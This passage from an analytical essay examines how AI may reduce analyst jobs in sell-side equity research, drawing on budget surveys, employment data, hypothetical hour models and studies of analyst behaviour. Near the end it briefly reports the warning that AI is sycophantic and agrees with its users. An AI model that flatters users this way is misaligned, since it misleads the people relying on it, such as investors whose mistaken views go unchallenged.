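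Research budgets are still weak in Europe, where Berenberg does most of its business. Substantive Research's *US Investment Research Budgets Recover Post-MiFID II* (2026) surveyed 50 of the largest asset managers and found that budgets grew by about 1% worldwide in 2025, with all of the growth coming from US firms. Among managers with more than $150 billion in assets, a typical US firm spends $8.6 million a year more on research than its European competitor. In the first half of 2025, the biggest banks raised their research prices by an average of 1.5%, while specialist brokers that depend on research for their income cut theirs by 0.5%, according to The Trade's *Buy-side AUM growth not equating to higher research budgets, report reveals*.

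European research budgets may recover, since British regulators have made it easier for managers to pay for research out of trading commissions again. Substantive Research expected the switch to begin in earnest in the second half of 2026. Berenberg cut analysts anyway, so it either expected little from the change or thought it could serve the extra demand with fewer people.

A change in British employment law may explain why the cuts came in November. Compensation for unfair dismissal, now capped at about £124,000, will have no cap from January 2027. Butcher reports in *Banks in London are planning rolling job cuts between now and Christmas* that six lawyers told Reuters of a sharp rise in job cuts at financial firms before Christmas. Banks often cut staff in the fourth quarter anyway. The change gave London employers that already wanted to cut staff a reason to do it sooner, but it doesn't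 explain why they wanted fewer staff.

The number of companies Berenberg continues to cover should make it clearer whether AI made the cuts possible. Before the cuts, its website listed more than 800 European companies, or about eight for each of 100 researchers. If 70 people cover the same list, each will have more than 11 companies, an increase of 43%. If the list shrinks by about 240 companies, Berenberg will have become a smaller research house, which can be explained without AI. The staff numbers are also uncertain, because the website listed "90+" analysts and sales staff combined, while Ghose puts the total above 140.

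### When faster analysts mean fewer analysts

Whether software that saves analysts time also costs them jobs depends on how much more research clients want once it is cheaper. The total amount of work is

hours = companies covered × hours per company.

Suppose a bank covers 1,000 companies and spends 200 analyst hours a year on each, a total of 200,000 hours. AI then halves the time per company to 100 hours.

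| Rise in coverage | Companies covered | Total hours | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100,000 | −50% |
| 60% | 1,600 | 160,000 | −20% |
| 100% | 2,000 | 200,000 | 0% |
| 120% | 2,200 | 220,000 | +10% |

If AI saves a share s of the hours spent on each company, coverage has to grow by s / (1 − s) to keep total analyst hours the same. Saving 20% of the hours requires 25% more coverage, saving 50% requires 100% more, and saving 75% requires 300% more. Demand for coverage is therefore less likely to keep up as the tools improve.

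With the time per company halved, coverage would have to double to keep analysts' total hours the same, and it's hard to see where that would come from. If a quarter of listed US companies still have no analyst forecast, as around 2008, covering them all would raise the number of covered companies by a third, and total hours would still fall by a third. Clients could ask for more analysts on companies that already have some, but a twenty-first analyst adds little where there are already 20.

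If the price of research fell by half along with the hours it takes, clients with fixed budgets could buy twice as much, and total analyst hours would stay the same. But some of the budget would go to software, and each tenth spent that way would cut the hours by a tenth. The largest clients also don't seem to want more coverage. In Substantive Research's *Benchmarking Analyst Quality In An AI-Driven Research Market* (2026), 80% of asset managers with more than $150 billion in assets expected research budgets to rise only slightly over two years, and 70% expected AI to produce routine "maintenance" coverage, the regular updates on companies where little has changed. They plan to pay for access to good analysts instead.

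### Which hours disappear

Halving the time per company is a strong assumption, because much of an analyst's work is conversation. The next table starts from a hypothetical 50-hour week for an analyst team and shows the hours the team would need with AI to cover the same companies, and then 60% more companies.

| Task | Before AI | With AI | With AI and 60% more coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating spreadsheets | 12 | 2 | 3.2 |
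| Reading filings and news | 10 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Drafting reports | 11 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Checking and approving reports | 2 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Talking to companies and their suppliers | 6 | 6 | 9.6 |
| Talking to clients and sales staff | 7 | 7 | 11.2 |
| Judging the distant years | 2 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Total | 50 | 25 | 40 |

To halve an analyst's weekly hours, AI has to remove more than four fifths of the time spent on spreadsheets, reading and drafting. The time spent on other work grows slightly because somebody has to check the AI's output.

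Total hours fall by 20%. Time spent on spreadsheets, reading and drafting, which is mostly junior work, falls by 71%, from 33 hours to 9.6, while time spent on everything else rises by 79%, from 17 hours to 30.4. A bank in this position would want more senior analysts and far fewer juniors. The greater demand for seniors depends on each new company needing as many conversations as the old ones did, which is doubtful if the new companies are small and few clients own their shares.

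Judgment about the distant years takes up 4% of the original week in this example. If the real figure is similar, AI's weakness at such judgment would protect few jobs, however important those years are to a stock's value. Nobody seems to have measured the figure directly, but three-year forecasts are scarce and clients rank earnings forecasts low, which suggests it is small. Ghose adds that hedge funds, which trade often and bet on events such as quarterly results, have become some of the sell side's largest clients.

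Banks do pay for some very long forecasts. In November 2026, Goldman Sachs analysts forecast that Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, would have more than $600 billion of revenue by 2030. Morgan Stanley analysts had earlier forecast that SpaceX's revenue would reach $3.4 trillion by 2040. Ghose says the story behind technology share sales is one of the things that actually pay analysts' wages. The bank earns fees from the company in these sales, so analysts have the strongest incentive to be optimistic in the long-range forecasts that bring in the most money. A machine that forecast more accurately wouldn't necessarily replace these analysts.

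### Employment and pay so far

Official figures show no fall in the number of financial analysts in the United States. O*NET OnLine's *Texas Employment Trends* lists 368,500 financial and investment analysts nationally in 2024, and the government's count for 2025 was 377,200. The Bureau of Labor Statistics total, which also includes financial risk specialists, was 443,100 in 2025, with median pay of $103,570.

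The government's job projections are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. It projected 21,100 additional jobs over the whole period from 2024 to 2034, and 25,100 openings each year. Only about one opening in twelve is a new job, and the rest replace people who retire or change occupation. Employers could shrink the profession by about 6% a year without dismissing anyone if they left those replacement posts empty.

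Sell-side research began shrinking long before generative AI. Euromoney's *Equity analysis* cites an estimate that the number of sell-side analysts in the US and UK fell from about 16,200 in 2000 to 9,300 around 2006. This 43% drop was proportionally larger than Berenberg's and was due in large part to weak trading commissions. Meanwhile, according to Ghose's *2031*, the number of buy-side analysts grew with the largest hedge funds, so some of the work moved from banks to their clients.

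Grennan and Michaely (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and High-Skilled Work*, studied how sell-side analysts responded to an earlier kind of AI competition between 2010 and 2016. They measured a share's exposure to AI by how many social media posts discussed the share, because firms such as TipRanks had begun to turn such posts into automatic share ratings. Popular companies differ from others in many ways, so the researchers relied on differences in headline length in *USA Today*. Shorter headlines lead to more posts, and their length depends largely on how much space the advertisements leave, which has little to do with the companies.

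Analysts who covered more of the exposed shares were more likely to leave the profession. About 3.9% of analysts left in a typical quarter, and exposure raised that rate by 15%, to about 4.5%. That is roughly 17% a year instead of 15%. Among highly accurate analysts, exposure raised the quarterly rate by 60%, but only from 0.7% to about 1.1%. Analysts with more exposure were more likely to move to jobs outside research, such as investor relations, where they explain a company to its shareholders.

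The analysts who stayed dropped exposed companies, took on others, and attended 25% more meetings with managers and investors. On calls with managers, they asked fewer questions about sales and more about things that are hard to measure, such as a brand. Their forecasts became more accurate and less biased, and a larger share were short-term. Share prices reacted less to their recommendations. Grennan and Michaely had no data on pay, but they infer from this weaker reaction that the analysts' pay fell.

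The study measures AI only loosely, because online discussion of a company can make an analyst's research less novel even if no software reads the posts. Michaely also owned a stake in TipRanks and sat on its board. The results are best taken as history. Analysts in 2010 to 2016 could switch to covering companies that few people posted about, but an LLM can read those companies' filings too, so switching probably protects analysts less now.

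In a 2026 survey, the Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA), a trade body for hedge funds and similar firms, asked which roles generative AI would affect most. Toulon, in *Portfolio managers are safe from AI. Analysts are not*, reports that 74% of respondents expected portfolio managers, who decide what a fund buys, to be the least affected, and none expected them to be the most affected. Respondents saw administrative staff as the most exposed, with investment analysts close behind.

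That ranking may partly reflect who answered. Fund managers have a reason to think their own jobs are safe, and AIMA's *2026 Generative Artificial Intelligence Questionnaire* (2026) offered participants early findings, which probably attracted firms already interested in AI. The ranking does match how firms use AI today. In a survey by the consultancy Mercer, 55% of asset managers had built AI into the investment process of at least one strategy, but InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026) reports that it had little effect on the choice of portfolios. In a more optimistic survey by Clearwater Analytics, which sells software to the industry, 61% of asset managers expected AI to improve their job security. Investment Week's *Majority of asset managers believe AI will enhance job security* (2026) presents this result as a challenge to more pessimistic accounts.

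### The dispute over junior staff

Much of the argument about junior "analysts" is about a different job from the one forecasting studies cover. In an investment bank's deal-making departments, an analyst is a recent graduate who prepares spreadsheets and presentations for mergers and share sales. Research departments also have juniors, who update models and draft notes for a senior analyst. The tasks are similar, so tools built for one group can do much of the other's work.

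Those who expect banks to need fewer junior analysts can cite new AI tools as evidence. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic released agents for financial firms in May 2026 that prepare presentations and credit memos. In September, OpenAI released a product that connects its GPT-6 Astra model to company databases. *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers* (Lucy, 2026) describes it as a possible threat to junior analysts. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo are clients of Rogo, a startup that automates financial modeling.

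*AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks are freezing hiring in some areas. Brett Caughran, a former portfolio manager at the hedge fund Citadel, said in May that many hedge funds no longer wanted juniors because AI agents did their modeling and meeting preparation. eFinancialCareers' *How is AI changing careers in financial research?* also quotes Citadel's chief executive, Ken Griffin, as saying that agents now do in hours or days work that once took people with advanced degrees weeks or months.

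The evidence on actual hiring is weaker. Davies wrote in November 2026, in *26-year-old JPMorgan analyst is now coming for Citi jobs*, that graduate hiring had not fallen across the industry, but doubted this would last. In Ghose's fictional account of the next five years, research and sales departments shrink by 25% by the end of 2028. Berenberg had already made a deeper cut, but it is only one bank.

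Adams (2026) argues against cutting juniors in *Wall Street's AI strategy could destroy its leadership pipeline*. A bank pays a junior partly for the work and partly to train a future senior, and software replaces only the work. A chief executive who saves money by cutting juniors in 2027 will probably have left by 2037, when the bank runs short of seniors. Adams quotes another bank chief who would hire twice as many analysts if productivity doubled, which pays only if the bank can find the extra business.

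An invented example shows the delay. A research department has 20 senior analysts and loses 10% of them a year, so it needs two replacements a year. Training takes five years and half the juniors drop out, so it has to hire four juniors a year. If it hires only two, the senior team stays at 20 for the first five years. After that, only one junior a year becomes senior, and ten years later about 13 seniors remain. A bank could hire seniors from rivals instead, but if every bank does this, none of them trains enough people.

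Adams coaches candidates for these jobs, which is a reason for some caution. The main statistic in the article also supports either side. PwC analyzed 2.4 million US entry-level jobs in all industries and found that those most exposed to AI were seven times as likely as the least exposed to require senior skills such as leadership. Openings for these roles grew by 35% between 2019 and 2025, while other entry-level openings fell by 10%. So there may be more jobs, but beginners without senior skills may not get them. Hale (2026), in *Top Goldman Sachs executive says new workers will be managing 'virtual army'*, reports that a Goldman Sachs executive expects new recruits to manage a "virtual army" of AI from the start. Managing software well requires recognizing when its work is wrong, which people have usually learned by doing the work themselves.

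Substantive Research counted 736 mid-tier sell-side analysts who left the market between 2023 and 2026, while banks kept their senior analysts and the juniors who support them. This contradicts the simple account that AI eliminates the most junior jobs. It may also bring the shortage of senior analysts forward, because mid-tier analysts are closest to promotion.

Nobody has measured how much of an analyst's judgment comes from routine work, and the answer probably depends on the kind of judgment. Years of reading filings and visiting companies plausibly build industry knowledge and relationships. We have little evidence that this work builds skill at long-range forecasting, since analysts' forecasts were less accurate than a random walk beyond one year in de Silva and Thesmar's data. If banks stop training people this way, the clearest loss will be industry knowledge. Firms could replace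 some of the practice by having juniors write down a forecast before they see the machine's, then scoring both. The scores would also show which juniors are good at forecasting distant years.

### What clients buy besides forecasts

Access to people is the service that AI threatens least for now. Analysts arrange meetings between investors and company managers, and they know suppliers and customers who will talk to them. Fergus Neve, an analyst at Rothschild & Co Redburn, told eFinancialCareers that phone calls and meetings with companies fill much of the day. Large clients seem willing to pay for this access, and The Trade's report suggests they may value relationships with analysts more than the research itself. But companies have built large investor relations teams that speak to shareholders directly, so analysts who only arrange meetings are also at risk.

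Clients also pay for explanation and argument. An investor who disagrees with a forecast can ask an analyst which assumption matters most and why other investors think differently. An LLM can answer such questions too, at any hour. Kanokogi warns, however, that AI remains sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with its user. This makes it little help to a fund manager who is wrong about a company.

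Ghose argues that research is only as valuable as the business behind it, and that banks increasingly use it to win trading, lending and share-sale business from clients. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, bought a minority stake in Wolfe Research in autumn 2026 to help win new customers. Goldman Sachs can recover the cost of its analysts from many businesses, but Berenberg has fewer, which may be why it struggled to keep one of Europe's larger research teams.

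Software can't be held accountable for investment advice, however good it gets. A bank is liable for the advice it publishes, so eFinancialCareers argues that a person has to approve each report and will want to check it first. However, a company called AIBNKO already sells equity research that it says no human touches. Even where a person does have to approve each report, this protects fewer jobs than it seems to, because one person can approve many reports. The limit is the time needed to check them, and in the study of FactSet's AI tool, forecasts became less accurate mainly among analysts who were already short of time. If Berenberg's remaining analysts take over their former colleagues' companies, they will have less time to check each one.
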